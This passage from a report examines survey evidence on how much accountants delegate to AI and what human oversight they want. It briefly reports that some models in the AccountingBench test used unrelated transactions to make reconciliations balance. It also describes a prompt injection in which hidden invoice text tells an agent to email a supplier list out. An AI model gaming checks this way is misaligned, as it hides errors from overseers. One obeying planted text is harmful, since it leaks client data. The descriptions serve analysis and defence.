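Other surveys had similar results, though. *AI Forecasting Jumps Among CFOs, But ROI Remains Elusive* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that the consulting firm Protiviti found 77% of finance organisations using AI, most commonly for forecasting. In *Most midsized companies now use AI for financial planning, survey finds* (WICPA, 2026), 34% of 431 finance leaders said they had fully integrated AI agents across financial planning and analysis.

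The 76% and the 41% measure different things. An analyst who asks AI for a first forecast, changes three assumptions and sends the result to the CFO is using AI in planning but still decides what the forecast is. The 34% for agents is harder to compare with Avalara's finding that 19% had agents working autonomously in planning and analysis, because "fully integrated" may include agents that wait for approval.

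KPMG's figures only weakly support its claim that AI's strongest gains are in work that needs judgement, including forecasting. Over the previous year, 64% of organisations reported at least a moderate improvement in forecast accuracy, compared with 65% for the efficiency of the close and 62% for error reduction. The shares were higher for decision quality (70%) and decision speed (71%), but quality in particular is hard to measure. Leaders who say that decisions have improved are mostly giving an opinion, whereas a company can check its forecasts against its eventual sales.

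Across six measures, an average of 76% of organisations that had deployed agents reported improvements, compared with 44% of those still planning to or with no plans. These answers do not show that AI caused the improvements. KPMG says the leading sectors already had cleaner data and tighter controls, which would help their forecasts with or without agents. A calmer market would also make most forecasts more accurate.

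Companies also seem to spend more conventionally than KPMG advises. O'Bannon (2026), in *45% of CFOs Say Their AI Investments Lean Toward Productivity*, reports that only 20% of finance AI projects lean towards improving decisions.

### Estimates that auditors review

An accounting estimate is a figure that nobody can look up, such as the value of an old factory or the share of customers who won't pay. In November 2026, O'Bannon reported in *AI Moves Into High-Stakes Financial Judgments, Raising the Bar for Governance* that AI has moved beyond operational and analytical tasks into estimates and judgements that external auditors review. This doesn't necessarily conflict with accountants' claims that they keep judgement for people, because AI can contribute to an estimate without making it, as it does at the consulting firm KSIB.

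AI can also affect an estimate that nobody has chosen to delegate. The audit firm RSM points out that AI can affect financial statements without preparing them or posting entries, simply by influencing the data and assumptions behind the reported figures.

The old factory needed a £1 million write-down at a discount rate of 10%. If the planning team adopts an AI forecast that raises the factory's expected income from £500,000 a year to £550,000, its value rises to £5.5 million and the write-down falls to £500,000. The accountant, who chose the discount rate and did the calculation, may well say that AI had no part in the estimate, but the forecast has raised reported profit by £500,000, two and a half times the auditors' materiality figure.

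If three-quarters of large organisations use AI in planning, some of its forecasts have probably reached the accounts through planning. AI output can also reach the accounts in bought-in figures. KPMG describes a bank whose financial reporting relied on AI-enabled valuations from an outside provider, with no defined way of obtaining assurance over them. A company that wants people to control its estimates therefore has to find out where the inputs came from, as well as who made the final calculation.

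### Month-end, board reports and sign-off

Finance leaders are far more reluctant to let AI complete a whole piece of work. Datarails surveyed 270 CFOs and finance leaders at large US companies, all of whom used AI somewhere in their finance processes (Bacudo, *CFOs spend 26% of time checking AI outputs, survey finds*, 2026). Only 5% trusted it to produce board-ready financial reports without human review, and 4% trusted it to handle month-end work. Their teams spent about a quarter of the working week verifying or correcting AI output (Datarails, *Finance Teams Now Spend a Quarter of Their Week Fact-Checking AI*, 2026).

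The 4% figure seems to conflict with the AccountsIQ article, which describes finance teams already using AI for month-end jobs. Most likely, people delegate steps rather than whole jobs. A controller might let AI match 900 bank transactions and draft the routine entries, but personally decide how much to set aside for a disputed bill. If asked, that controller would say they readily delegate reconciliations but not month-end.

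In the survey Gaetano describes, 84% of executives trusted AI to be accurate, but an executive who does could still want someone to review its work. Even if AI gets 99 figures in 100 right, a board paper with 300 figures would have three wrong on average.

In DataSnipper's survey, 38% of respondents were comfortable with AI giving final audit sign-off, which is surprisingly high for something DataSnipper presents as the profession's "red line". Some may have taken "sign-off" to mean marking a working paper complete, rather than signing the audit report. It is also easy to be comfortable with the idea when it is hypothetical, as in the UK, where a human partner signs the report anyway.

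| Task | Comfortable with AI doing it alone | Current use of AI | What people tend to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting data | DataSnipper: 80% | DataSnipper: 79% find AI valuable for it | Interpreting the figures |
| Emails and summaries | No figure | ICAS: 53% for emails and editing, 46% for summaries | Deciding what matters |
| Accounts payable | Financial IT: 64%, for finance actions in general | O'Bannon: 67% for particular tasks | Exceptions that need judgement |
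| Drafting | DataSnipper: 66% for documentation | FRC: 61% for narrative in company reports | Management's opinions and outlook |
| Forecasting | Financial IT: 41% | KPMG: 76% in financial planning | Decisions based on the forecast |
| Accounting estimates | No figure | O'Bannon: AI now contributes to some | Choosing assumptions, final review |
| Month-end work | Bacudo: 4% | TechRadar: reconciliations and routine entries | Completing the close |
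| Board-ready reports | Bacudo: 5% | No figure | Review before the board sees them |
| Final audit sign-off | DataSnipper: 38% | No figure | The signature |

The percentages come from different groups answering different questions, so small gaps between rows mean little.

### What partners and junior staff see

Willingness to delegate also depends on seniority. In DataSnipper's survey, 96% of partners and other leaders were comfortable with AI extracting data autonomously, compared with 78% of staff without management roles. The gap was wider for trust in AI to deliver quality and scale, at 79% of leaders and 50% of non-managers. DataSnipper attributes the difference to junior staff seeing the tools' mistakes at first hand, while partners review the work later, probably after someone has corrected it.

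At Beever and Struthers the pattern was nearly the reverse. Junior staff drove the adoption of ChatGPT to save time on repetitive work, while senior staff often saw it as a risk to audit quality and data security. The two groups of seniors may have been judging different things, since a partner can trust a tool the firm has approved and still worry about what trainees type into a chatbot.

Senior staff may not know how much their teams have delegated to AI. In the FRC's research, senior respondents reported using AI to draft narrative significantly less often than junior ones. The FRC suggests that first drafts are less visible to senior people. A finance director could therefore say in good faith that people write the company's commentary, when an analyst is using Copilot for the first drafts.

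## How much human involvement they ask for

Accountants who let AI do a task usually still want a person to check it. In one survey of senior audit and accounting staff, nearly two-thirds said auditors should always validate AI output that they rely on for a professional conclusion. It is much less clear how thorough they think the check should be, because few surveys distinguish between, for example, opening every invoice and glancing at a monthly total.

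### Five degrees of involvement in a payment run

Companies usually pay suppliers in batches called payment runs. Suppose the furniture maker's next run has 300 payments worth £900,000 in total. One of them, £12,000 for timber, is about to go to a fraudster who has tricked the company into changing the supplier's bank details. A proper check takes two minutes per payment and includes looking at whether the bank account has changed.

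| Degree of involvement | What the AI does | What the person does | Checking time | What happens to the £12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides, AI drafts | Lists the invoices due and suggests which to pay | Checks each invoice, chooses which to pay and enters the payments | Over 10 hours | Safe if the person notices the new account |
| Person approves each output | Prepares 300 payments | Checks and approves each one before the money leaves | 10 hours | Safe if the person notices the new account |
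| Person reviews exceptions | Pays 285 and holds 15 | Checks the 15 | 30 minutes | Safe only if the system holds payments to changed accounts |
| Person monitors and samples | Pays all 300 | Watches the totals and later checks ten payments at random | 20 minutes | Gone, with a 1 in 30 chance that the sample reveals it |
| No person involved | Pays all 300 | Nothing | None | Gone until the real supplier asks for its money |

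Nearly all the saving comes from reviewing exceptions instead of approving each payment, but the company then depends on how it defines an exception. Checking 15 payments protects the £12,000 about as well as checking 300 if the system holds every payment to a recently changed account, but if it holds only payments above £50,000, the £12,000 goes to the fraudster.

The word "output" is also ambiguous. Banking software commonly lets a manager approve a whole run at once. If the run counts as one output, a manager can approve every output in under a minute by looking at the £900,000 total and clicking "approve".

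A company can use several degrees of human involvement at once. For example, staff might review exceptions among ordinary invoices but approve every change of bank details. These degrees classify the person's work, whereas the five tiers of autonomy that Hsu and colleagues proposed classify software by what it may do without approval. Two companies with the same agent may therefore supervise it quite differently.

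### What "always validate" covers

In IDC's survey for Caseware, 64% of respondents said that validation should always be required when auditors rely on AI in professional judgements. *US audit firms shift focus from AI adoption to oversight* (Williams, 2026) reports that the figure was 73% in the United States, the highest of the six markets. Americans made up about 40% of the sample, so if the 64% is unweighted, the figure for respondents elsewhere was about 58%.

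The American respondents were no more sceptical of AI than respondents overall. More of them agreed that it can enhance audit quality (63%, compared with 53% overall), and the same share (36%) thought it could undermine professional judgement. Adoption was also the same, with 66% of firms having adopted or piloting AI both in the US and overall. Perhaps American auditors worry more about lawsuits or inspections, but the published results don't include a reason.

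The 64% covers only output that supports a conclusion, so a respondent could insist on validation and still let AI schedule client meetings unchecked. Even for conclusions, a validation requirement is hard to apply. Suppose an AI tool reads 10,000 purchase invoices and marks 40 as unusual. An auditor can look into all 40, but the conclusion that purchases are free of material error also depends on the 9,960 invoices the tool passed, which nobody is going to read. The auditor could test a sample of those, or plant some false invoices to see whether the tool finds them. Some respondents may have meant this kind of testing, while others may have meant that a person should check everything.

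Caseware's *Data Analysis and AI Literacy Emerge as the Defining Skills* (2026) reports that respondents were comfortable with first-year staff using AI for administration, information gathering, and data review and pattern detection. For second- and third-year staff, the tasks included first drafts of deliverables and help with technical research. Most respondents were not comfortable with AI for decision-support analysis or client-facing preparation, according to Accounting Today's *Auditors worry AI undermines professional judgment, trust*.

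This order seems to depend on how close the work comes to a client or a conclusion, rather than on how easily a junior could spot a mistake. If AI finds nothing odd in a ledger, a first-year who has seen few ledgers has little basis for doubting it. Someone who asks AI which rule applies to a lease can at least look up the paragraph it cites. Yet respondents would give pattern detection to first-years and keep technical research for people with more experience. They may be counting on a more senior member of the audit team to review the first-year's work, as usual. But that reviewer will probably see only the payments the tool flagged.

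Only 28% of respondents felt very or extremely prepared to retrain staff to use AI effectively. If everyone answered both questions, at least 36% wanted auditors to always validate AI output but felt less prepared than that to do the retraining.

### "Non-negotiable" at the roundtables

Participants at eight roundtables held by the IAASB, the international audit standard-setter, also viewed human-in-the-loop oversight as "non-negotiable", even as systems become more autonomous (*Outcomes and Next Steps Technology Quality Management Roundtables*, 2026).

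The same participants expected AI agents to collaborate with auditors at first and eventually run audits from end to end, while people provide oversight and judgement. Such a system might take thousands of small steps in a week, so an auditor could hardly approve every output. The practices that firms described are also better suited to monitoring AI and reviewing exceptions than to approving each output. Some firms certify tools in tiers, test them repeatedly, monitor them in use, and have a procedure for escalating unusual behaviour to a person. Adoption varied considerably between firms.

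Participants agreed on keeping a human in the loop, but they envisioned that person doing much less than IDC's respondents seem to want. Their conditions for trust included "appropriate evaluation" of AI outputs, which is weaker than always validating them. They also wanted clear accountability, as much explanation as the tool's purpose requires, and continued checks that it still works as expected. The IAASB is preparing guidance on how its standards apply.

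The 243 participants included 38 from regulators and audit oversight authorities but only five investors or other users of accounts, so the agreement is mostly among people who perform, regulate or study audits. The IAASB presents its findings as "global insights and regional nuances", but its summary doesn't link any of them to a particular region.

*AI and the auditing profession*, Clive McKegg's account of one session, shows more disagreement. McKegg attended the November 2025 roundtable in Auckland and wrote about it for Audit Assistant, which sells software mainly to auditors of charities and smaller businesses, so he has an interest in how small firms respond to AI. Participants agreed that auditors cannot outsource their judgement or ethics, and those who used AI extensively stressed cross-checking its sources. Several described AI agents as the profession's inevitable goal, yet the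 group seemed to agree that agents carry the greatest risk. In one scenario, an agent doing a junior's work introduced the same error into every audit it worked on, and nobody noticed until it was too late.

McKegg proposed focusing instead on rules-based tools whose inputs and outputs an auditor can verify, but reports that the suggestion "was not applauded". The disagreement was thus about which technology to supervise, not whether to supervise it.

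People from audited organisations regretted that auditors relied on technology so much that they spent less time talking to managers and directors in person. More checking of AI output wouldn't help with this, and might make it worse if auditors reviewed flagged transactions instead of visiting the factory. An auditor who walks through the warehouse may notice problems that the ledger doesn't show, such as warped timber.

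### Whether harder work calls for more review

If people want more oversight of more important work, they should ask for more review when a task is harder. Rost and Stephany (2026) tested this in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* with an experiment inside a regular survey of German firms. They posted questionnaires to the chief executives of 11,748 firms and used the answers of 1,435, about half in manufacturing and half in information technology, media and knowledge-intensive services. Nearly all the answers arrived between June and August 2026.

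Rost and Stephany asked all respondents to imagine that their company needed extra capacity for work that entry-level employees typically do. For a randomly assigned half of the firms, the work was standardised and clearly structured, with examples such as data maintenance and simple research. For the other half, it required professional judgement, contextual knowledge and independent problem-solving, as in interpreting information or preparing an individual recommendation. Respondents then rated how important it would be for a human to review the AI's results critically, from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (very important). Of the 1,435 respondents, 1,359 gave a rating, and most of the rest answered that they generally don't use AI.

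Managers rated review at 4.32 on average for the standardised work and about 0.15 points higher for the complex work. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and it stayed almost the same when Rost and Stephany accounted for industry, company size and experience with AI. But it is small. The task description accounted for only 0.6% of the variation in the answers, so individual managers differed from one another far more than the two groups' averages did.

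One reason for the small gap between simple and complex work is that a manager who already rates review of simple work at 5 can't go higher for complex work. A question about minutes of review per document might have revealed a larger gap. The ratings also don't distinguish a manager who would read everything from one who would test a monthly sample, since both could consider review very important.

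Task complexity had a much larger effect on whether managers would use AI at all. Their stated likelihood of using AI instead of hiring an entry-level employee averaged 3.21 for standardised work and was 0.54 points lower for complex work. These managers seem to deal with difficult tasks mainly by keeping them with people, and to want human review of whatever they give to AI. This fits the finance surveys, in which trust varies greatly by task but support for human oversight is broad.

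Firms using more kinds of AI rated human review slightly higher, by about 0.06 points for each additional kind. This part of the study was not experimental, so it cannot show that using AI caused the higher ratings.

The sample included some tax consultants and other professional firms, but the questions were not about finance. A manager can also say that review is very important without having to fund it. An employer who had to pay for an extra reviewer might distinguish more sharply between data maintenance and individual recommendations.

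### What American finance workers asked for

The people who do a task may want more or less human involvement in it than their managers do. Between January and May 2025, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about their own tasks. They used a five-level "Human Agency Scale". The AI handles the task alone at H1, needs minimal human input at H2, is an equal partner at H3, needs human input to succeed at H4, and can't function without continuous human involvement at H5. Separately, 52 AI researchers and practitioners rated which level was feasible with existing technology.

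Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks most often chose H2, while the experts most often chose H1. The gap was far wider for financial examiners, who inspect banks and other institutions for compliance with the law. The examiners favoured H4, while the experts again favoured H1. Both occupations were among the ten with the greatest disagreement between workers and experts.

Workers in general wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary on 47.5% of the 844 tasks, and two levels more on 16.4%, according to the website for Stanford SALT Lab's *Future of Work with AI Agents* project. The experts were judging what AI could do, not what a regulator should let it do. An examiner might accept that AI can find a breach in a bank's records and still want a person to decide whether to accuse the bank of it. AI agents have also improved greatly since the experts gave their ratings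 in early 2025, so the technical case for human involvement is now weaker.

Shao and colleagues also asked workers how much they would want AI to do each task completely. On a five-point scale, payroll clerks gave an average of 4.60 to issuing and recording pay adjustments for earlier errors or backdated rises, making it the third most wanted automation of all 844 tasks. Tax preparers gave the maximum of 5 to scheduling appointments with clients. Accountants and auditors gave 1.75 to preparing, examining or analysing accounting records and financial reports, which put it among the 20 tasks workers least wanted AI to do.

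A mistake in someone's pay hurts that person directly, so the payroll result is surprising if harm to individuals is a reason for keeping work with people. Payroll clerks may have considered the calculation simple enough to trust to AI, or just found it tedious. Accountants had to give a single score for both preparing a report and examining it for errors, even if they were happy for AI to do only the first, so their result is not a clear refusal.

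These figures also come from very few people. The sample included ten financial examiners, ten payroll clerks and ten tax preparers, and each person rated only tasks they had done before. After allowing for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, Shao and colleagues found that differences between tasks explained only about 5% of the remaining variation in the desire for automation. Most of the rest came from people rating the same task differently. An average for "accountants" can therefore hide strong disagreement, much as the average for the German managers did.

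The agency scale measures how much collaboration respondents thought a task would need to be done effectively. It doesn't measure how much checking they thought should follow, as in the supervision of a payment run. A bookkeeping clerk could choose H2 because the AI needs little help with an invoice, and still want to read the entry before it goes into the ledger.

### The case for checking rules instead of outputs

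In an interview with AAT Comment, Lucy Cohen, president of the UK's Association of Accounting Technicians (AAT), rejects the idea that a person should check every output. Cohen distinguishes between predictable systems, which follow fixed rules, and probabilistic ones, such as language models. For a predictable system, people should own the rules, approve changes to them, monitor the overall results and handle exceptions, but stay out of routine processing. Cohen argues that a probabilistic system "should not be permitted to write to the ledger at all." It can make suggestions, but a fixed rule or a qualified person must decide.

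The argument for predictable systems rests partly on Cohen's own trial, in which the work took about four times as long when accountants ran every stage as when they handled only exceptions. Cohen says error rates were also 32 to 96 times higher, at 1% to 3%. Dividing 1% by 32 or 3% by 96 gives about one error in 3,200, so the range probably comes from comparing a single figure for the system with a general range for people. Cohen cites no published study of the trial, and the clients were very small businesses, whose books are usually simple.

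The trial also tested a different kind of involvement from the one most survey respondents want, because the accountants operated the system rather than reviewing its finished entries. Someone who types or selects data at each stage has many chances to introduce a mistake. A reviewer who compares a finished entry with the invoice may overlook an error, but will introduce one only by overruling a correct entry. Cohen's figures are evidence against having people operate the system, but provide little evidence about whether a final check is worthwhile.

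The reasoning is more convincing than the figures. A fixed rule treats identical invoices identically, so once an accountant has confirmed that the rule is right, checking another thousand such invoices adds almost nothing. The danger is a case the rule's author didn't foresee. Suppose a rule records every bill above £10,000 from an engineering company as equipment. It would misclassify all twelve of the furniture maker's £20,000 repair bills and refer none of them to a person, because each bill meets the rule's conditions.

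Reviewing exceptions would miss this error, but monitoring might catch it. A controller who sees equipment rise by £240,000 in a year when the company bought no machines will ask why. Cohen includes monitoring, and wants accountants to learn to review whole populations of transactions. A company that adopted only the rules and the review of exceptions would lack the check most likely to find a bad rule.

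Cohen's ban on probabilistic systems is harder to defend in full. The main objection to these systems is that they can give different answers to the same input and nobody can recover the working afterwards. Suzuki's tests support the first point for commercial language models, but Suzuki also got a privately run model to give repeatable answers. Repeatable answers still don't come with reasons, so if a model codes the timber as "repairs" every time, an accountant has no rule to correct.

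Cohen says that a financial record must be demonstrable from source evidence and have an unbroken trail back to the primary document. The further claim that every output of a probabilistic system fails both tests is too strong. If software records £12,000 of timber and attaches the invoice, the order and the delivery record, an auditor can confirm the entry without knowing how the software produced it, just as they can confirm a clerk's entry without knowing what the clerk was thinking. The lack of a reliable explanation matters more when the documents don't settle the answer, such as whether work on a roof was a repair or an improvement. A clerk can explain that choice and the auditor can challenge it, but a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached the answer.

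Cohen also warns that a model that misclassifies a supplier will do so consistently for every client, which makes the mistake look like a normal pattern. This risk is serious, but it applies at least as much to fixed rules, which repeat their mistakes every time. It is a reason to monitor both kinds of system and no particular reason to ban one of them.

Cohen would let a model read an invoice as long as a separate matching process and an approved set of rules decide how to post it. If the model misreads £1,200 as £12,000, comparing the invoice with the purchase order will reveal the mistake. An electricity bill has no purchase order, so the company would need another check, such as comparing the amount with last year's bills. A vendor could meet the ban in name only by using a fixed rule that posts the model's proposed entry whenever its confidence score reaches 95%. Cohen would reject that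 because a confidence score doesn't show which rule applied to which evidence.

The ban would affect an area where accountants already use AI heavily. Stanford's business school reports that accountants use generative AI tools mainly for bookkeeping, and that nearly half said the tools helped them meet deadlines more reliably and improve accuracy. This suggests that a complete ban would have drawbacks, at least for firms that now let AI post routine entries. It doesn't refute Cohen, since accountants may approve the entries themselves and are only giving their impression of the accuracy.

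The ledger is also an odd place for the only firm limit. Cohen considers generative AI safe for summarising legislation and drafting commentary because neither enters the ledger. But a wrong summary of a tax rule can lead a client to claim relief it isn't entitled to, and a summary of board minutes that omits the possible factory closure can leave a £1 million write-down out of the accounts. A wrongly coded timber invoice needs only a correcting entry if someone finds it before the accounts are published. If the furniture maker wanted one absolute limit on what a language model may do alone, barring it from changing bank details or releasing money would protect the £12,000 better than barring it from the ledger.

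## Why they want a person to decide

Accountants give five main reasons for keeping a person in charge of work done by AI. Somebody must answer for the result, and often nobody can verify it or explain how the software reached it. The software also makes mistakes, and using it may expose client data. Better models would weaken some of these reasons more than others.

The fullest evidence comes from the opinion questions that ACCA and CA ANZ put to their 1,600 respondents. The two bodies also held roundtables in the UK and the Asia-Pacific region.

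| Risk or statement | Answers |
|---|---|
| Relying on AI-generated insights that nobody can independently verify | 67% highly concerned, 9% well prepared |
| Making significant decisions from incomplete or biased data | 67% highly concerned, 12% well prepared |
| Finance professionals should answer for the outputs of AI tools they use | 71% agree |
| Accountants should decline analytics tools whose decisions nobody can fully explain | 49% agree |
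| Efficiency justifies a potential loss of human oversight | 28% agree, 47% disagree |

### Someone has to answer for the result

The 71% who would hold professionals responsible share their institutes' position. Chartered Accountants Worldwide's *Artificial Intelligence and trust in the Chartered Accountancy profession* states that responsibility always rests with the accountant, who cannot delegate it to an AI system or its vendor.

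People are less sure that responsibility rests with them personally. Thomson Reuters' *The Future of Professionals Report 2026* (2026) draws on responses from more than 1,800 professionals and executives, not only accountants, in over 60 countries. Of these, 47% said final responsibility for an error in AI-assisted work lies with the individual professional. More than half didn't give this answer, though Thomson Reuters calls it "unambiguous". For example, if a trainee uses a firm-approved tool that invents a tax rule, a respondent could hold the firm's accountants responsible but blame the partner who chose the tool, not the trainee.

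Chartered Accountants Worldwide also lists "accountability gaps" as a risk, because it is unclear whether a tool's users or its developers should answer for harm. This is probably compatible with the rule that the accountant always answers. The rule most likely describes what accountants owe their clients and the public, while the uncertainty is about whether they can legally recover any of the cost from the developer.

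Accountability is a strong argument for putting a named person in charge of an AI system, but a weaker one for having someone approve every output. A CFO already answers for invoices that clerks code, and can do so because they choose the staff and the software, set limits on both, and can stop a process that is going wrong. A CFO could answer for an AI system's entries in the same way, without reading them all.

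Software can't take over that role, because nobody can discipline it. An accountant who signs false accounts may lose their job or their licence, which gives them a reason to be careful. A vendor could promise to cover losses from its tool's errors, but an investor who asks why the old factory is still in the books at £6 million would still need an explanation.

Responsibility improves the work only if the person has the means to meet it. If everyone answered both questions, at least 62% of the ACCA and CA ANZ respondents hold professionals responsible for AI output but don't feel well prepared to deal with output they can't verify. If a controller receives 2,000 AI-generated entries at five o'clock on the last day of the close and has to sign by six, the board will know whom to blame for errors, but the signature won't make the entries more accurate.

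### Results that nobody can verify

ACCA and CA ANZ found their largest gap between concern and preparedness on this risk, and they conclude that it worries finance professionals more than losing their jobs to automation. In total, 93% of respondents were at least moderately concerned about it.

The question's wording probably raised these figures. It was about relying on insights "that can't be independently verified", which would worry a careful accountant whoever had produced them. The answers show how seriously people take this problem, but not how often AI causes it. Most respondents felt at least somewhat prepared for specific challenges, so the 9% figure doesn't mean that everyone else is unable to cope.

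Many results that look unverifiable are just slow to verify. Suppose an AI tool reports that the furniture maker's profit margin fell because oak became more expensive. An analyst can test this by comparing two years of timber invoices, but that might take an afternoon. If the board meets in an hour, there isn't time. If the tool linked the claim to the invoices and showed the calculation, the check would take a few minutes. ACCA and CA ANZ suggest that workflows combining different types of AI may be more reliable and easier to audit than agents alone.

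In Thomson Reuters' *Tax industry trends 2026* (2026), 94% of professionals said AI outputs must be grounded in authoritative content before they would trust a tool with client work. Such grounding would make checking easier, because a tax adviser can open the cited rule and read it, but a tool can still apply the correct rule to the wrong facts. Thomson Reuters has a commercial interest in this finding, as the article ends by recommending its own tax assistant, which uses the company's reference content.

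A better model can't fully make up for bad records. One roundtable participant told ACCA and CA ANZ that in many large organisations "you can't even trust what comes out of the ERP", the central system that holds a company's operational and financial data. ACCA's *AI driving increased use of real-time data by accountants* (2026) reports that data quality is a problem for 42% of respondents.

Departments may also define the same word differently. For example, the furniture maker's sales team might count a £400,000 hotel order as revenue in March, when the hotel places it, while the accountants count it in May, when the company delivers. An AI tool that adds March revenue from the sales report to May revenue from the ledger will count the order twice. An analyst who checks the two figures separately will find nothing wrong, because each matches a company record. A good model might flag the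 conflict, but someone at the company still has to decide which definition each report should use.

Nobody can verify a forecast in advance, whether a person or an AI makes it. People who prefer a human forecaster must therefore have a reason other than verifiability, such as the forecaster's knowledge of facts that aren't in the ledger.

ACCA and CA ANZ found that people with more generative AI skill felt better prepared for unverifiable insights, so they recommend training as a remedy. ACCA reports that 72% had only basic skills or none. But people rated both their own skill and their own preparedness, and someone who overrates one is likely to overrate the other. A better test would be to give trained and untrained staff the same AI-written report with ten planted errors.

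### Reasoning that nobody can explain

Many of the 49% who would decline tools whose decisions nobody can fully explain probably had a less demanding kind of explanation in mind. Taken literally, their answer would rule out the chatbots that accountants use every day, at least for analysis, because nobody can fully explain how a large language model arrives at a particular sentence.

Thomson Reuters found that 90% of professionals wanted the reasoning behind an output to be "explainable and defensible". An explanation in the strict sense describes what caused the model to give its answer, while a defence gives reasons for accepting it. Suppose a model recommends a 9% discount rate for the old factory, made up of 8% for a typical manufacturer and 1% because the factory depends on one customer. An auditor can check whether 8% is typical and whether relying on one customer justifies the extra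 percentage point. If both are true, the rate may be defensible even if the model arrived at it in some other way. Human valuers also sometimes choose a number by instinct and work out the justification afterwards.

However, a justification can sound reasonable and be wrong. In a scenario that ACCA and CA ANZ developed with an AI agent, a fictional company's AI tool flags a 15% rise in utility costs and attributes it to a cold winter. The analyst accepts this without checking. The real cause is a faulty maintenance schedule that has left machines running inefficiently, so the company keeps paying too much. The analyst needed evidence of the cause, such as data showing whether the extra energy went to the heating or to the machines.

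In other cases the actual cause matters more. Suppose a tool cuts the credit limits of 40 small shops and cites late payment each time. All 40 may have paid late, but the tool may have ignored equally late payments by large chains. Someone who reviews the 40 decisions one by one will find a good reason for each and miss the pattern. Comparing small and large customers with similar payment records would reveal it, and the company can do this without knowing how the model works. Chartered Accountants Worldwide warns that bias is a particular risk where AI classifies people or recommends actions that affect them.

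A roundtable participant told ACCA and CA ANZ that accuracy "may not always be the most important thing to measure", and suggested a combination of observability and explainability instead. Observability means being able to see what a system did, such as which records it opened or entries it changed. It is easier to achieve than a full explanation because software can log its own actions. If an agent misstates the March timber cost, the controller may see from the log that it never opened the delivery record, and so know what to fix.

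### Who would give up oversight for efficiency

Only 28% of respondents thought that efficiency justifies a potential loss of oversight, while 47% disagreed and the remaining quarter took neither side. Some of that quarter may have found the question too general, because it didn't specify how much time the company would save or what it would stop checking. A respondent might agree to stop reviewing taxi receipts to save a day a week, but not to stop reviewing loan forecasts to save an hour.

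The answers also varied by region. ACCA and CA ANZ say respondents in China, East Asia, and Turkey and Eurasia were the most likely to favour efficiency. Respondents in East Asia, South Asia and the Middle East disagreed most noticeably with declining tools that can't be explained. ACCA and CA ANZ don't give percentages for these regions, and some of the groups were small. Turkey and Eurasia made up 1% of the sample, or about 16 people, so its result could have moved by more than ten points if two or three of them had answered differently. The Middle East had about 48 respondents, China about 64 and South Asia about 96.

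These regional differences may be due to company size, seniority or how often respondents use AI, rather than culture. The UK and Oceania made up 46% of the sample, so the global percentages mostly reflect views there and in a few other regions.

### Mistakes

In 2025 the accounting software company Penrose built AccountingBench, a test in which language models closed a real software company's books month by month for a year, and compared the results with an accountant's version. The best models stayed close to the accountant's version in the early months but diverged from it as they carried old errors forward. Some also used unrelated transactions to make a reconciliation balance, which is worse than an ordinary mistake because a reconciliation is meant to reveal that something is wrong.

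Models have improved greatly since then, so AccountingBench is a poor guide to how often current ones fail. The way errors built up is still relevant, because even rare errors add up over a long task. If each of ten steps is right 98% of the time, and the steps fail independently, the whole sequence is right only about 82% of the time. ACCA and CA ANZ raise the same concern about agents. A check after each step would help, provided the agent can't force it to pass.

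In *Human + AI in Accounting* (2025), Choi and Xie studied AI use at 79 small and mid-sized firms. AI use was associated with a monthly close 7.5 days faster and ledgers that were 12% more detailed. Neither figure directly measures accuracy, since a detailed ledger can still be wrong. The accountants were working alongside the software, so the study is evidence that accountants can do well with AI. This doesn't conflict with the AccountingBench results, which came from models working alone.

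Suzuki measured inconsistency in document checks, and Cui and Alexander measured it in data analysis. Inconsistency is also a sign of mistakes, since at least one of two contradictory answers is usually wrong. But consistent answers can still be wrong, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

Whether a person should review a model's work depends on its error rate, the cost of a mistake and the cost of the review. Suppose an AI tool miscodes one invoice in 100, each mistake costs £40 to put right later, and a reviewer would catch 70% of these mistakes. Reviewing an invoice then saves 28p on average (1% × 70% × £40). If the review takes two minutes of a clerk's time at £30 an hour, it costs £1, so it isn't worth doing.

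Now suppose the tool also prepares tax relief claims, again gets one in 100 wrong, and a wrong claim costs £100,000. A review that catches 70% of errors saves an average of £700 per claim, so it is worth paying an adviser £300 for it. If a better model gets only one claim in 1,000 wrong, the average saving falls to £70 and the review costs more than it saves. As models become more accurate, fewer tasks would therefore need review, starting with those where mistakes cost the least.

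But the company has to know the error rate first. To be 95% confident that a tool makes no more than one error in 1,000, someone has to check about 3,000 randomly chosen results and find no errors. The furniture maker could do this for invoices, since it pays 300 in one run. It may claim tax relief only once or twice a year, so it would never have enough claims of its own to check. It could rely on the vendor's tests or other companies' experience, but those may involve simpler claims. The vendor may also replace the model before enough results have been checked.

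Concerns about accuracy will therefore last longest for rare and expensive decisions, even if the models are already very good at them. A person's review partly makes up for the models' lack of a track record on these decisions. But people also make mistakes on rare tasks, and few companies know their own staff's error rates.

### Client data

In a Thomson Reuters survey, 96% of professionals said AI must safeguard confidential data before they would trust it with client work. This high figure is weak evidence of how much they would give up for confidentiality, because they could agree without giving up anything. Legaltech Monitor's *Thomson Reuters Future of Professionals report warns of widening gap* (2026) points out that the survey's findings on what professionals require closely match how Thomson Reuters markets its legal AI products.

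Legaltech Monitor reports that 34% of professionals use unapproved AI tools in ways their organisation can't see. The share is 41% among those who think their organisation is moving too slowly on AI. Slow adoption may push people towards their own tools, but keen users are probably more impatient and more willing to break the rules anyway. In the same survey, 41% lacked access to AI built for professional work.

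Having a person make the decision does little to prevent this kind of leak. If a trainee pastes the furniture maker's board minutes into a personal chatbot account, the plan to close the old factory has left the firm before the chatbot replies. A partner who then reviews the summary can improve it but can't undo the leak. Confidentiality is a good reason to control which tools people use and what they put into them, but not much of a reason to have a person approve the output.

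Chartered Accountants Worldwide asks firms whether they allow only approved, enterprise-grade tools for confidential work, and whether they anonymise sensitive information where they can. But removing the furniture maker's name from its minutes won't help much if the minutes still mention the town where its factory is and a hotel chain that buys a fifth of its output.

Agents are different because they can send data out themselves. Chartered Accountants Worldwide mentions prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI tool will read. A fraudster could send an invoice with instructions in tiny white text for the agent to email the supplier list to an outside address. A person who had to approve emails to new addresses might stop this. A fixed rule that blocks such emails might also stop it, without the risk that someone in a hurry approves one unchecked.

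### What a better model would leave

| Reason | What would weaken it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Someone must answer | Vendors that pay for their tools' errors | Boards and investors wanting a person to question |
| Nobody can verify the result | Links to source documents, cleaner records | Forecasts and estimates that depend on the future |
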